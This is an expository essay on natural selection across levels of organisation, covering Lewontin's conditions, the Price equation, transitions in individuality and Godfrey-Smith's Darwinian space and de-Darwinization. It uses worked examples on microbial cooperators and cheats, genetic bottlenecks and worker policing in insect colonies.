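# De-Darwinization, and whether populations of AI systems undergo natural selection

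## Natural selection and the levels at which it acts

Natural selection is the process by which a trait becomes more common in a population because individuals with the trait leave more descendants, which inherit it. In the textbook case, the individuals are organisms. The philosopher Samir Okasha gives the example of zebras in *The Units and Levels of Selection*. Faster zebras escape more predators and so leave more foals, their foals tend to be fast too, and the average running speed rises over generations. But a zebra consists of cells, which also vary and multiply, and it lives in a herd with other zebras. Selection might also act on cells or herds, and it might act in opposite directions at different levels. Darwin encountered this problem with the sterile workers of insect colonies, which raise another insect's young.

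The levels at which selection acts matter for explaining how cells that once lived alone came to form bodies, and how solitary insects came to form colonies. One answer, which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls de-Darwinization, is that the parts lost most of their capacity to evolve independently. Stating this answer precisely requires a definition of selection that applies to cells as well as to whole animals.

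### Lewontin's conditions

The usual definition of natural selection comes from *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970), in which the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ (variation), different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness), and parents resemble their offspring in how much they contribute to later generations (heritability). The population evolves while all three conditions hold.

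Lewontin emphasized that the conditions are not specific to genes or organisms. Heritability requires only a correlation between parent and offspring, which can arise through chromosomes, other parts of the cell or culture. Anything that varies, reproduces and inherits traits can evolve, from molecules to species. Selection does not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in a surplus of broth undergo selection if one divides faster.

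One of Lewontin's examples involves nothing alive. Spiegelman and colleagues put a single molecule of RNA into a mixture of RNA's building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced variants, some of which were copied faster than the original. In the presence of a chemical that hinders copying, a resistant variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute.

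Lewontin's 1970 wording needs some repair because fitness itself need not be heritable, as Godfrey-Smith (2007) pointed out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height is heritable. Average height then rises in the next generation, even if height no longer affects fitness by then. Offspring must inherit the trait, as Lewontin later worded it. Parents and offspring only have to be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations, so inheritance can be far from exact copying.

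Godfrey-Smith also showed that counting offspring can be a misleading way to measure fitness. If one type of cell splits in two every day and another every second day, each cell leaves exactly two offspring, but the faster type takes over because it doubles each day while the slower type multiplies by about 1.41. Fitness is therefore better understood as the rate at which an entity or type leaves copies or descendants. A collection that meets Lewontin's conditions is a Darwinian population. Variation, heritability and fitness differences all come in degrees, so a collection can meet the conditions fully or only weakly.

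### The Price equation

George Price, who came to evolutionary theory from chemistry and science journalism, put the same logic into algebra in papers of 1970 and 1972. The equation compares two collections, usually parents and offspring. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains the notation: each parent has a trait value z and a fitness w, and Δz is the difference between a parent and the average of its own offspring. With a bar for an average over the population, the change in the average trait is

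Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The average trait changes for two reasons. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures how much the trait and fitness vary together across parents, and is the contribution of selection. The second term, E(wΔz), is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, weighted by each parent's number of offspring. Biologists call this term transmission, and it covers all other causes of change, such as biased mutation.

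The derivation takes only a few steps, which Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, sets out. Let q be a type's share of the parents and q′ the share of the offspring that descend from it, so that q′ = qw/w̄. Let z′ be the average trait among those offspring. The total change is then Σq′z′ − Σqz. Add and subtract Σq′z, and the total becomes

Σ(q′ − q)z + Σq′(z′ − z)

The left sum is the change caused by types becoming more or less common, and it equals Cov(w, z)/w̄. The right sum is the change caused by offspring differing from their parents.

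Critics have emphasized that this derivation doesn't depend on any facts about the world. Van Veelen and colleagues likened the equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one more goal than the opponent. Frank, apparently the first to call the equation a mathematical tautology, accepts that description but argues that restating a quantity in an equivalent form can still reveal relations that were hard to see. The equation works as a definition of selection and as a bookkeeping method, but it yields no predictions without added assumptions about fitness and inheritance, and it cannot by itself follow a population through many generations.

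The accounts become useful here because they can cover more than one level. Let the entities in the equation be groups instead of individuals. A group's average trait can change because of selection among its own members, so one can apply the equation again inside each group. If individuals breed true and the groups are of equal size, the result is

Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z)/w̄ + E[Cov(w, z) within each group]/w̄

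where W and Z are a group's average fitness and average trait. The between-group term, on the left, is positive if groups with more of the trait produce more offspring per member. The within-group term is the average, over the groups, of the association between trait and fitness among members of the same group.

### Cooperators and cheats

The two terms can have opposite signs. For example, a population of microbes might contain cooperators, which release a substance that helps every cell around them, and cheats, which use the substance but don't make it. Group A has 8 cooperators and 2 cheats, and group B has 2 cooperators and 8 cheats. A cheat's fitness is 1 + 2p, where p is the proportion of cooperators in its group. Making the substance lowers a cooperator's fitness by 0.5, to 0.5 + 2p.

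| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness of a cooperator | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.86 on average |
| Fitness of a cheat | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.64 on average |
| Offspring of cooperators | 16.8 | 1.8 | 18.6 |
| Offspring of cheats | 5.2 | 11.2 | 16.4 |
| Cooperators' share before | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| Cooperators' share after | 0.764 | 0.138 | 0.531 |

The share of cooperators falls within each group but rises in the population as a whole. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It happens because most cooperators live in group A, which leaves 22 offspring, while group B leaves 13.

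The Price equation separates the two effects. Average fitness is 2.2 in group A, 1.3 in group B and 1.75 overall, so each group's average fitness differs from the overall average by 0.45. Each group's share of cooperators differs from the overall share by 0.3. The covariance between groups is therefore 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135, and dividing by 1.75 gives a between-group term of +0.077. Inside each group the covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.08, which gives a within-group term of −0.046. The two terms add up to +0.031, which is the rise in the overall share of cooperators from 0.500 to 0.531.

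The gain does not last if the same groups continue. With the same fitness rules, the cooperators' overall share climbs to about 0.58 in the third generation and then falls towards zero, because by then nearly everyone lives in group A, where cheats are taking over. For the gain to last, something has to keep producing groups that differ. *Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats* models one such process, in which groups repeatedly grow, merge into one pool and then seed new groups in varying proportions.

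Cooperation spreads only if the groups differ enough. An earlier article in Frank's series, *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011), measures this difference with r, the fraction of the variation in a trait that lies between groups. In the example r is 0.09/0.25, or 0.36. The same r is the coefficient of relatedness in the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, under which costly help spreads when rb > c. The benefit to the recipients is b, and the cost to the helper is c. Here b is 2 and c is 0.5, so cooperation spreads whenever r is above 0.25. Sorting the microbes into groups of ten at random would give an r of only about 0.1, and cooperators would decline.

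Relatedness in this sense most often comes from family ties, but it need not. In Okasha's account of Hamilton's later work, it requires only that help goes to other helpers more often than it would by chance. Gardner concludes that kin selection and group selection are two ways of dividing up the same quantity, though biologists had debated them for decades as rival explanations of altruism. Okasha notes that many biologists still regard them as alternatives.

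The between-group term can be nonzero even when groups have no effect on fitness, so it does not always measure selection "acting on" groups. Shelton and Michod (2020), in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, discuss herds of deer in which each animal's speed affects only its own survival. If one herd has 8 fast and 2 slow deer, another has 2 fast and 8 slow, and each fast deer leaves two offspring while each slow deer leaves one, the Price equation assigns 36% of the change in the proportion of fast deer to selection between herds.

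A rival method, contextual analysis, estimates how an individual's fitness depends on its own trait and, separately, on its group's. It correctly shows no group effect among the deer, but it also shows group selection in cases where every group has the same output, which seems just as wrong. The two methods give different results even for the microbes, where contextual analysis splits the +0.031 into +0.103 for the group and −0.071 for the individual. Okasha and Otsuka argue in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, rightly, it seems, that the terms stand for causes only if one adds assumptions about what causes what. Those assumptions are part of the set-up in the microbe example, but biologists have to work them out for real organisms.

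### Transitions in individuality

The groups of microbes don't produce new groups, so their "fitness" is just the average output of their members. Okasha, following Damuth and Heisler, distinguishes this from a stronger kind of group selection, in which a group's fitness is the number of new groups it founds. A human body has fitness in the stronger sense because it produces new bodies. In a transition in individuality, parts that used to reproduce alone come to form a collective that reproduces and undergoes selection as a unit.

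According to *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015), a major transition requires that the parts can now replicate only as members of the collective and that there is little conflict among them. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) lists three standard cases.

- **The eukaryotic cell**, the kind of cell found in animals, plants and fungi, arose when one single-celled organism engulfed another. Descendants of such engulfed cells survive as mitochondria, the structures that supply most of the cell's energy.
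- **The multicellular body** began with cells that stayed attached to their parent cell after division. In an animal, most cells belong to the soma, which builds and runs the body but founds no new one. Only the germ line, which produces eggs and sperm, can do that.
- **The insect colony** began with offspring that stayed with their mother and helped to raise siblings. In honeybees and leaf-cutter ants the queen lays most of the eggs, and the workers forage, nurse and defend.

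Many cooperative groups lack mutual dependence, sufficient freedom from conflict, or both. West and colleagues find that the slime mould *Dictyostelium* lacks both, because its cells can live singly for many generations and gather into a fruiting body only in harsh conditions, when some of them cheat. Social aphids have little conflict, but their queens can still breed without helpers. *Melipona* bees depend on one another but have too much conflict.

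The biologist David Queller divided the transitions into fraternal ones, which unite relatives, as in bodies and insect colonies, and egalitarian ones, which unite unlike partners, as in the eukaryotic cell. Queller (2000) argued in *Relatedness and the fraternal major transitions* that high relatedness allowed some cells and some insects to give up reproduction. Hamilton's rule shows why. In the form Bourke uses, helping spreads if the number of extra siblings a helper raises, times its relatedness to them, exceeds the number of offspring it forgoes, times its relatedness to them. In a clone of cells both relatednesses are 1, and in the family of a female that mated with a single male both average one half. Because the two are equal in each case, they cancel out, and helping spreads if the extra siblings outnumber the offspring forgone.

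Because a bacterium is unrelated to its host, it can pass on its genes through the host's offspring only if its own descendants travel with them, so both partners have to go on reproducing. West and colleagues say that passing the symbiont from host parent to offspring is one thing that can keep the partners together, since a symbiont that helps its host breed then gives its own descendants more hosts to live in. Unrelated partners also have a different advantage, because they can bring different abilities from the start, whereas relatives begin much the same and divide the labour later.

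### When selection among the parts harms the whole

Lewontin's conditions still hold for the parts after a transition. Cells in a body still mutate, pass their mutations on when they divide, and divide at different rates. Lewontin counted tumours as natural selection among cells, in which lineages that have lost the normal control on growth multiply and crowd out the rest.

The same thing happens at smaller scales. In the "poky" mutant of the bread mould *Neurospora*, defective mitochondria displace normal ones, apparently by suppressing their replication. A "red" mutant of another mould, *Aspergillus*, carries a particle that outreproduces its normal counterpart inside the cell, but a mould with only the mutant particle dies. Lewontin's most elaborate case comes from house mice, in which certain gene variants get into more than the expected half of the sperm. Mice with two copies die or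 are sterile, and a small population goes extinct if all its members are the sterile kind. So selection among chromosomes favours these variants, while selection among mice and among populations works against them.

Cheats can also undermine groups of microbes. *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations* describes a model in which cheats spread, the shared resource runs short and the population shrinks. The population recovers only because, when few cells remain, some groups happen to contain only cooperators and outgrow the others, until new cheats invade.

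One of the main arguments against group selection in the 1960s, which Okasha traces to the biologist G. C. Williams, was that individuals turn over much faster than groups, so selection among individuals should swamp selection among groups. Cells also turn over faster than bodies, so the same argument should apply to them. Bourke argues that the earliest bodies held together because they were small clones, with too few cell divisions for mutation to create rivals. This cannot fully explain whales or oaks, whose cells divide a vast number of times. By Williams's reasoning, large bodies should keep breaking down as their fastest-dividing cells take over. Some do get cancer, but most hold together long enough to reproduce, so something must keep selection among their cells weak.

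## Darwinian populations, from clear cases to marginal ones

A population can meet Lewontin's conditions without changing. Godfrey-Smith's chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* gives an example, adapted from the philosopher Robert Brandon, with two large and two small individuals that reproduce asexually. The large ones have three offspring in total and the small ones have one. Offspring tend to resemble their parents, but one of the large parents' offspring is small, so the next generation again has two large and two small individuals. If large individuals have size 2 and small ones size 1, the selection term of the Price equation is +0.25 and the transmission term is −0.25, so they cancel.

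Other populations meet the conditions and do change, but the change produces little. Selection among the cells of a worker ant, for example, will never build anything like an eye. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, therefore treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. In paradigm cases selection can build complex adaptations, while marginal cases meet the conditions only weakly or partly. In a symposium with the same title as the book (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), Godfrey-Smith replied to reviews of this framework by Queller and the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Kim Sterelny, who supplied the ant example.

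The framework's main device is Darwinian space, in which each population is a point and each dimension is a property scored from 0 to 1. Paradigm cases lie near the corner where all the scores are high. Nobody has a procedure for measuring most of these properties, as Godfrey-Smith acknowledges, so the scores are rough judgements. Queller still finds them useful for comparing cases.

### Five dimensions

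The five dimensions matter because they affect whether selection can build complex things. Godfrey-Smith argues that selection multiplies what it favours, and so changes what mutation can produce next. This differs from the common comparison of selection to a sieve, which can only remove what already exists. Suppose an eye needs one more mutation, which works only in individuals that already have the others. If the mutation occurs once in a million births, and 100 such individuals are born in each generation, the average wait is 10,000 generations. If selection has made them so common that a million are born in each generation, the average wait is about one generation. An eye requires many rounds of this process, and a low score on any of the five dimensions can stall it.

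**Fidelity of inheritance (H)** is how closely offspring resemble their parents. When H is low, copying errors break up an adaptation faster than selection can add to it. Perfect fidelity is not ideal either, because it produces no new variants. Sterelny argues that, in practice, high fidelity always depends on a copying process like DNA's, or on something that evolved through one, such as the human brain. Godfrey-Smith claims only that evolution could in principle happen without such copying.

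**Abundance of variation (V)** is the supply of differences among individuals. Without it selection has nothing to sort.

**Reproductive competition (α)** is the extent to which one individual's reproductive success reduces that of others. When α is low, a successful type can multiply without displacing others. In Lewontin's example of bacteria with surplus broth, the slower strain keeps growing too. α also helps determine which individuals belong to a population. Sterelny gives the example of possums living on two hills in Canberra with a stretch of city between them. Possums from different hills rarely meet, so they barely compete and are only weakly one population. But a single number cannot represent every pattern of competition. A tree competes with its neighbours, and they compete with theirs, yet trees a kilometre apart hardly affect each other. Sterelny regards α as a placeholder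 for something more complicated, which seems right.

**Smoothness of the fitness landscape (C)** is high when small changes in an organism make small changes in its fitness. Biologists picture a landscape in which similar organisms stand close together and height represents fitness. When C is low, the landscape is so rugged that no gradual path leads upwards, and a population gets stuck on a poor design. Nilsson and Pelger's model of eye evolution assumes high C, with each small gain in visual resolution bringing a small gain in fitness.

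**Dependence of reproductive differences on intrinsic character (S)** is high when individuals have more or fewer offspring because of what they are like, rather than where they are or what happens to them. If lightning kills one of two nearly identical animals and the other has many offspring, the difference isn't due to their character. When most differences are of this kind, the population drifts at random. Low S limits evolution even when the differences follow a pattern. Possums tend to settle near their birthplace, so they "inherit" a location, and those in good places have more offspring. Over time the population shifts towards the good places, but this doesn't give possums any new abilities.

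### When collectives reproduce

All of this assumes that we can tell which organisms are the offspring of which, and that is hard with many plants and colonies. Thousands of seemingly separate aspen trees may be shoots from a single root system. In 1977 the biologist Daniel Janzen proposed treating everything that grows asexually from one fertilized egg as a single individual, so many scattered dandelions could be one plant. Godfrey-Smith objects that on this view bacteria would not reproduce when they divide, unless they mutated, although they plainly evolve. He holds that if a strawberry's runners produce plants that vary, pass on their differences and produce different numbers of new plants, selection can act on them, whether or not we call the process growth.

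A later chapter, Godfrey-Smith's *Individuals* (2018), distinguishes three kinds of reproducer. Cells are simple reproducers, which contain their own machinery for reproduction. Genes and viruses are scaffolded reproducers, because something else has to copy them. Bodies and colonies are collective reproducers, made of parts that themselves reproduce. Three more dimensions apply only to collectives:

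- **Bottleneck (B)** is how far the life cycle narrows before a new collective forms. If the collective starts from one cell, a mutation in that cell passes to all the others and can affect the whole of development. When B is low, the new collective starts as a large sample of the old one, and a new mutation is present in only a few of its parts.
- **Reproductive specialization (G)** is high when only some parts can found new collectives, as with a germ line. When G is low, most parts can still do so on their own account.
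- **Integration (I)** is the degree to which the parts divide the labour and work as a unit. When I is low, the collective is little more than individuals that live side by side.

Humans score high on all three. An oak also starts from one cell, but its G (reproductive specialization) is low because any branch can bear acorns. A mutation at the tip of a branch can enter only that branch's acorns, and the cells of two branches may have last shared an ancestor centuries ago. Aspen shoots have a lower B (bottleneck) than oaks because each starts from a piece of root many cells wide. The piece is still narrower than the tree it becomes, so the shoot makes a partial fresh start. A slime mould has some reproductive specialization but no bottleneck, since many separate cells crawl together to form it.

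Buffalo herds are near the opposite corner from humans. When a herd grows and splits, one could say that only the buffalo have reproduced, just as one could say that only cells reproduce when a human has a child. The three dimensions distinguish the cases, because a herd splits without passing through a bottleneck, has no specialized breeders and has little division of labour. Living together is not enough to raise the scores. Ryan (2016), in *The Evolution of Biological Individuality by Social Niche Construction*, for example, contrasts honeybees with communal sweat bees, whose females can all breed.

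### Body cells, empires and a computer virus

The somatic cells of a human body, those outside the germ line, score high on H because they copy their DNA accurately. Ryan rates their V as very low because they all descend from one fertilized egg, but they do accumulate mutations. Godfrey-Smith estimates about 1.8 new mutations per division, so two cells whose common ancestor lived 40 divisions ago would differ at about 144 places in their DNA. Most of these differences have no effect on the cell.

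Their low S is a more important limit. However fast a liver cell divides, its descendants die with the body, while a germ-line cell can have descendants in later generations. This difference depends largely on where the cells ended up in the embryo. Dennett adds that body cells compete less than their single-celled ancestors did, except in cancer. The movement of cells from the paradigm corner to this position is an example of de-Darwinization.

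An empire that grows by conquest is harder to place, because growth is not clearly reproduction. Godfrey-Smith treats as marginal the similar case of the Nuer and the Dinka, two African peoples, in which a tribe's growth takes the place of founding new tribes. Godfrey-Smith's discussion of metamorphosis gives one reason to agree. A caterpillar "produces" at most one butterfly, and if nothing can leave more than one successor, fitness can differ only while the population keeps shrinking. If ten empires differed in military skill and fought wars of conquest, one could be left after nine wars, and selection among empires would stop. It could continue only if empires founded new ones that resembled them.

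When infected machines copy a computer virus without errors, the virus multiplies freely and its fidelity of heredity (H) is perfect. But it has no variation (V), so only the number of copies can change. If someone releases a second version that spreads faster, that version may take over, and then change stops again. The computer virus is a marginal case because it lacks variation, not because it relies on other machinery to copy it. HIV relies on its host's cells in much the same way, and Godfrey-Smith counts HIV as a paradigm case.

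### Dennett's objections

Dennett called the space and the idea of de-Darwinization the book's most valuable contributions, but objected to Godfrey-Smith's reluctance to describe reproduction in terms of information. In Dennett's thought experiment, a couple have their genomes sequenced. A computer shuffles the two sequences as happens when eggs and sperm form, and a laboratory builds the resulting DNA and puts it into an egg. The child is clearly theirs, although they gave the laboratory only information. Dennett concludes that ordinary reproduction is also fundamentally the transmission of information.

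Godfrey-Smith agrees about the child but rejects the conclusion. A computer could also blend measurements of the couple's faces and use the result to build a robot. A computer's ability to do part of a job does not show that the job consists of processing information. Evolution requires only that structure reappear in the next generation.

This dispute has little effect on where populations belong in the space, because neither side thinks parents must contribute matter to their offspring. The philosopher James Griesemer had proposed such a requirement, but Godfrey-Smith rejects it because of retroviruses such as HIV. The infected cell builds new virus particles from its own materials, so the particles need not contain any part of the parent virus, yet retroviruses evolve very effectively.

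Dennett's more important objection is about persistence. Before anything could copy itself, some chemical cycles and membranes lasted longer or grew more than others. Dennett suggests that this kept useful features around long enough for new ones to join them, much as a university's student body keeps some of its character while its members come and go. In his book, Godfrey-Smith had granted that persistence can take the place of reproduction but called it a weaker basis for novelty. Dennett complains that Godfrey-Smith gave no reason for calling it weaker.

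Godfrey-Smith's reply doesn't address the complaint, but the example of the eye suggests an answer. If a useful membrane has a thousand descendants, the next improvement might occur in any of them, rather than only in a single membrane that merely lasts. This argument is weaker against growth, since a larger thing may also have more places where change can occur. Ryan goes further and argues that differences in growth or persistence can count as differences in fitness even without reproduction.

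The third disagreement is about describing genes as agents that pursue their own spread. Godfrey-Smith thinks this misleads people, while Dennett and Queller defend it as a useful shortcut. Queller asks whether selection would favour a gene that gives a full sibling one extra offspring but leaves a half sibling with three fewer. Relatedness is 1/2 to the full sibling and 1/4 to the half sibling, so from the gene's "point of view" the gain is 1/2 and the loss is 3/4, and selection would not favour it. A full genetic model would take much longer to give the same answer.

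In response, Godfrey-Smith describes a model by Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli in which the shortcut fails. Some asexual organisms carry gene A and others gene B. Each gene makes its carrier release a substance that helps its neighbours, and releasing it lowers the carrier's own fitness. An organism with both genes dies. If carriers of A interact with carriers of B, and organisms with neither gene interact with each other, both genes can spread, even though no carrier helps another carrier of the same gene. Anyone looking for a gene that helps copies of itself would find none, and would wrongly expect the helpers to die out. The example is a good argument against the idea that every altruistic act must have a selfish gene behind it. It is a weaker objection to Queller's calculation, because on Hamilton's later view help only has to go to other helpers, whichever gene makes them help.

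### Partnerships, beavers and single letters of DNA

Sterelny doubts that paradigm populations and complex adaptations go together as closely as the framework implies. Bullhorn acacias grow hollow structures that house ants, and the ants guard the trees. A tree and its ants form an intricate, well-adapted unit, but the unit doesn't reproduce. The trees and ants reproduce separately, and a young tree's ants need not descend from those of its parent.

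Godfrey-Smith answers that the partnership evolved through two ordinary Darwinian populations, each part of the other's environment. This preserves the link between paradigm cases and complexity, but it means that one can't always judge what selection will produce from one population alone. Godfrey-Smith also suspects that a tree and its ants would evolve more complex adaptations if they reproduced together. They reproduce separately, and one species of ant removes so many buds that it effectively sterilizes its tree.

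Sterelny also questions the importance of S. Living in a secure lodge is not an intrinsic property of a beaver, but beavers with better lodges left more young, so elaborate building evolved. Sterelny proposes that the *causes* of the resemblance between parent and offspring should be intrinsic, whether or not the traits are. Godfrey-Smith could reply that a beaver's tendency to build well is intrinsic and the lodge is an effect of that tendency. Either way, a low S should mean that success depends on circumstances the individual did little to bring about, as with the lightning and the possums.

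Queller's main objection concerns genes, which Godfrey-Smith regards as mostly marginal. Genes copy themselves more faithfully than organisms do, they vary, they compete with alternative versions, and their effects influence how well they spread, so they seem to score well on all five dimensions. Godfrey-Smith finds them hard to count because many overlapping stretches of DNA qualify equally well as "a gene". Queller suggests using the smallest unit that varies, usually a single letter of DNA, and treating each position in the genome as a separate population.

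Treating single DNA letters as the individuals solves the counting problem but lowers the scores. DNA has four letters, so once all four are present at a position, no new type can appear there. With so few types, asking about smoothness makes little sense. S also falls, because a letter's success depends heavily on the letters around it. Longer stretches of DNA do better on both dimensions but have vague boundaries. The same material can therefore be in different parts of the space depending on what one counts as an individual.

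Queller also points out that Godfrey-Smith is inconsistent in accepting that selection acts on "selfish" stretches of DNA, such as those that get into more than half of an animal's sperm, when they seem to have the same defects as other genes. Godfrey-Smith concedes the problem and offers a partial solution, which is that some of these stretches have clearer boundaries than ordinary genes. A rearrangement of the chromosome keeps some from being broken up, and others move around the genome as a unit. By Godfrey-Smith's own standard, stretches without such boundaries should count as marginal too.

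## De-Darwinization: how parts lose the capacity to evolve on their own

Populations can move through Darwinian space over time, and de-Darwinization is movement away from the paradigm corner. In a transition in individuality, the parts move this way because the new collective changes how they reproduce. Godfrey-Smith writes that they "lose—in part—the features that give rise to a significant Darwinian process". This loss is an unintended result of changes in how the collective grows and reproduces.

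De-Darwinization differs from cooperation because it is defined by what selection among the parts can still produce. *Local Interaction, Multilevel Selection, and Evolutionary Transitions* (Godfrey-Smith, 2006) describes organisms on a grid, each of which interacts only with its four nearest neighbours. Helpers can spread there if they tend to live next to other helpers. These organisms cooperate but remain as Darwinian as before, because their neighbourhoods overlap and so form no separate groups that could limit their members' reproduction.

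Losing the ability to live alone is also different from de-Darwinization. HIV cannot reproduce outside a cell, yet it is a paradigm case of evolution by natural selection. A worker honeybee navigates, forages and fights by herself but will probably leave no descendants. In the symposium by Dennett and colleagues, Sterelny notes that parts also tend to become simpler after a transition. This simplification often accompanies de-Darwinization, but a cell could keep all its abilities and still have no descendants outside the body it belongs to.

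Some selection among the parts also continues. During an infection, the immune cells that make antibodies mutate their antibody genes at a high rate, and the cells whose antibodies bind best to the microbe divide the most. This is natural selection, and the body depends on it. But the improvements end when the person dies, because no immune cell can found a new body.

### Starting from one cell

A single-cell bottleneck lowers V, the abundance of variation, among the parts, which then differ only by mutations that have occurred since.

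The example of cooperators and cheats shows how much this can matter. A cooperator's fitness was 0.5 + 2p and a cheat's was 1 + 2p, where p is the proportion of cooperators in the group. With two mixed groups, the cooperators' overall share rose only from 0.500 to 0.531. Now suppose a single cell founds each group and half the founders are cooperators. Each group is then all cooperators or all cheats. A cooperator has a fitness of 2.5 and a cheat a fitness of 1, so ten cooperators leave 25 offspring and ten cheats leave 10. The cooperators' share rises to 25/35, or 0.714, in one generation.

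The within-group term of the Price equation is zero because no group contains both types. Each group's average fitness differs from the overall average of 1.75 by 0.75, and its share of cooperators differs from the overall share by 0.5. The between-group term is 0.75 × 0.5/1.75, or +0.214. If single cells keep founding the groups, the ratio of cooperators to cheats grows by a factor of 2.5 each generation, and the cooperators' share reaches 0.862 and then 0.940. In the original example, the gain soon reversed because the same two mixed groups continued.

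Wider bottlenecks work less well. The table assumes that the founders come at random from a large population with equal numbers of each type, and that they contribute equally to their group.

| Founders per group | Within-group term | Between-group term | Cooperators' share after one generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.214 | 0.714 |
| 2 | −0.036 | +0.107 | 0.571 |
| 4 | −0.054 | +0.054 | 0.500 |
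| 10 | −0.064 | +0.021 | 0.457 |

If each group starts with k randomly chosen founders, the fraction of the variation that lies between groups, r, is 1/k. Cooperation spreads in this example only if r is above 0.25, so each group must have fewer than four founders.

New cheats can still arise when there is a bottleneck, but their advantage is short-lived. If one cell in a group of ten cooperators mutates into a cheat, its fitness is 2.8 and its neighbours' is 2.3. The cheat's offspring then start groups in which no cell makes the shared substance, so their fitness is only 1. The neighbours' offspring start groups of cooperators and have a fitness of 2.5. After two generations, the cheat has 2.8 descendants and each neighbour has 5.75.

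This depends on keeping out cells from elsewhere. Marmosets usually have fraternal twins, and Godfrey-Smith describes how the embryos exchange cells through links between their placentas. Each twin begins as one cell but is born as a mixture of two genotypes.

The bottleneck also affects the collective. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) point out in *Evolutionary Connectionism* that reproduction through a single cell suppresses fitness differences among a giraffe's cells while allowing giraffes to inherit fitness differences from their parents. Ryan (2013), in *Evolution of genetic bottleneck*, expected both effects in a model in which the bottleneck evolves. Over several generations, the association between traits and fitness should weaken among cells and strengthen among collectives. Ryan notes that biologists describe this result differently. Godfrey-Smith would say that the bottleneck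 removes variation among the cells, and Bourke would call it kin selection. The biologist Richard Michod would say that the bottleneck shifts fitness differences from the cells to the groups, though this description is disputed.

One of Ryan's explanations for the evolution of bottlenecks is a feedback between cooperation and the structure of the population. To see how this could work with the microbes, suppose that groups usually have ten random founders, and that a mutation makes its carriers found groups alone. Founding alone raises a cooperator's average fitness from 1.6 to 2.5 and lowers a cheat's from 1.9 to 1. If the two types start out equally common, the gain and the loss cancel, so the mutation has no overall advantage at first. But carriers that cooperate reproduce more than carriers that cheat, so after one generation 71% of carriers are cooperators. From then on the mutation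 spreads along with cooperation.

### Germ lines, queens and policing

An early germ line lowers S, the dependence of reproductive differences on intrinsic character, because a cell's position in the embryo largely determines whether it can have descendants in later generations. If the embryo instead set aside its germ line late, fast-dividing cell lineages could first fill much of the body and so supply more of the eggs or sperm.

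The 2026 preprint *De-Darwinizing the proteome* applies this idea to the origin of life. According to the RNA-world hypothesis, early RNA molecules both carried heredity and did the chemical work inside primitive cells. They were therefore capable of open-ended evolution, but they could also compete with one another inside the cell. The preprint describes the genome as the original germ line. Modern cells copy their DNA but not their proteins, which do most of the chemical work, so a protein cannot multiply at the cell's expense.

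In an insect colony, one member's monopoly on reproduction has a similar effect. Honeybee workers rarely have offspring, so they hardly compete with one another to reproduce, and α is low. S is also low, because whether a female larva becomes a queen or a worker depends mainly on what the workers feed it. Such a monopoly was probably less secure in the earliest colonies. Bourke argues that conflict over which female would replace the founding queen was one of the main conflicts at the origin of insect colonies.

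The monopoly has a gap, because workers in many species of bees, ants and wasps can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. A worker's relatedness to her own son is 1/2 and to her brother only 1/4, so selection would favour laying. Whether it also favours stopping *other* workers from laying depends on how many males the queen mated with. If she mated with n males, and each fathered an equal share of the workers, a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is

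1/8 + 1/(4n)

A worker's relatedness to a brother is 1/4. Her average relatedness to other workers' sons is 3/8 if the queen mates with one male, 1/4 if she mates with two, and 0.15 if she mates with ten. Honeybee queens mate with many males, so a worker is more closely related to the queen's sons than to the sons of most other workers. Honeybee workers eat one another's eggs, which biologists call worker policing. Policing lowers S, because a worker's inborn tendency to lay eggs makes little difference to how many sons she leaves. Bourke also suggests that policing helped some species evolve larger differences in size between queens and workers.

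Sometimes a lack of information is enough to prevent conflict. When a queen has mated with several males, a worker could spread more copies of her own genes by raising full sisters as new queens instead of half sisters. But workers cannot tell the two apart well enough, so Bourke classes the conflict as potential rather than actual.

Michod (2022) proposes that genes that change how cells develop could evolve together with the structure of cell groups, and so create the first true group functions. Michod's examples are a separate germ line and cells policing one another, neither of which would help a cell living alone.

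### Genes and mitochondria

Multicellular bodies could begin without internal conflict partly because the conflicts from earlier transitions were already under control. Bourke's examples include conflict among the genes in a genome and between nuclear and mitochondrial genes.

An animal normally carries two copies of each gene, one from each parent. In meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, each copy usually has an even chance of entering any given egg or sperm. A gene variant therefore cannot outdo its partner within the body through its own effects, so S is close to zero between the two copies. Apart from luck, the variant can spread only by helping the whole animal reproduce. The mouse variants that get into more than half of the sperm are exceptions.

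Bacteria don't need such a rule because the cell copies its chromosome as a whole, so, as Sterelny explains, the genes on it succeed or fail together. In sexual species, paired chromosomes swap segments, and genes that were together in a parent can end up in different offspring. Godfrey-Smith holds that this swapping allowed small genetic elements to evolve separately. Sex therefore brought genes closer to the paradigm case, a change that fair meiosis partly reverses.

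Most animals inherit mitochondria only from their mothers. This lowers V, because an embryo does not start out with two unrelated sets. It also lowers α, because mitochondria from different family lines do not compete. Maternal inheritance protects the cell from, for example, a harmful variant like the one in the "poky" mould, which displaces normal mitochondria. If both parents passed on their mitochondria, such a variant could enter a new family line at every mating. When only the mother passes them on, the variant stays among her descendants, and it declines if they do badly.

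Mitochondria still evolve somewhat on their own. Godfrey-Smith notes that they keep multiplying and dying inside the cell, partly on their own schedule, and that a dividing cell shares them out more or less at random. But they have lost most of their original genes to the nucleus, so less in them can vary.

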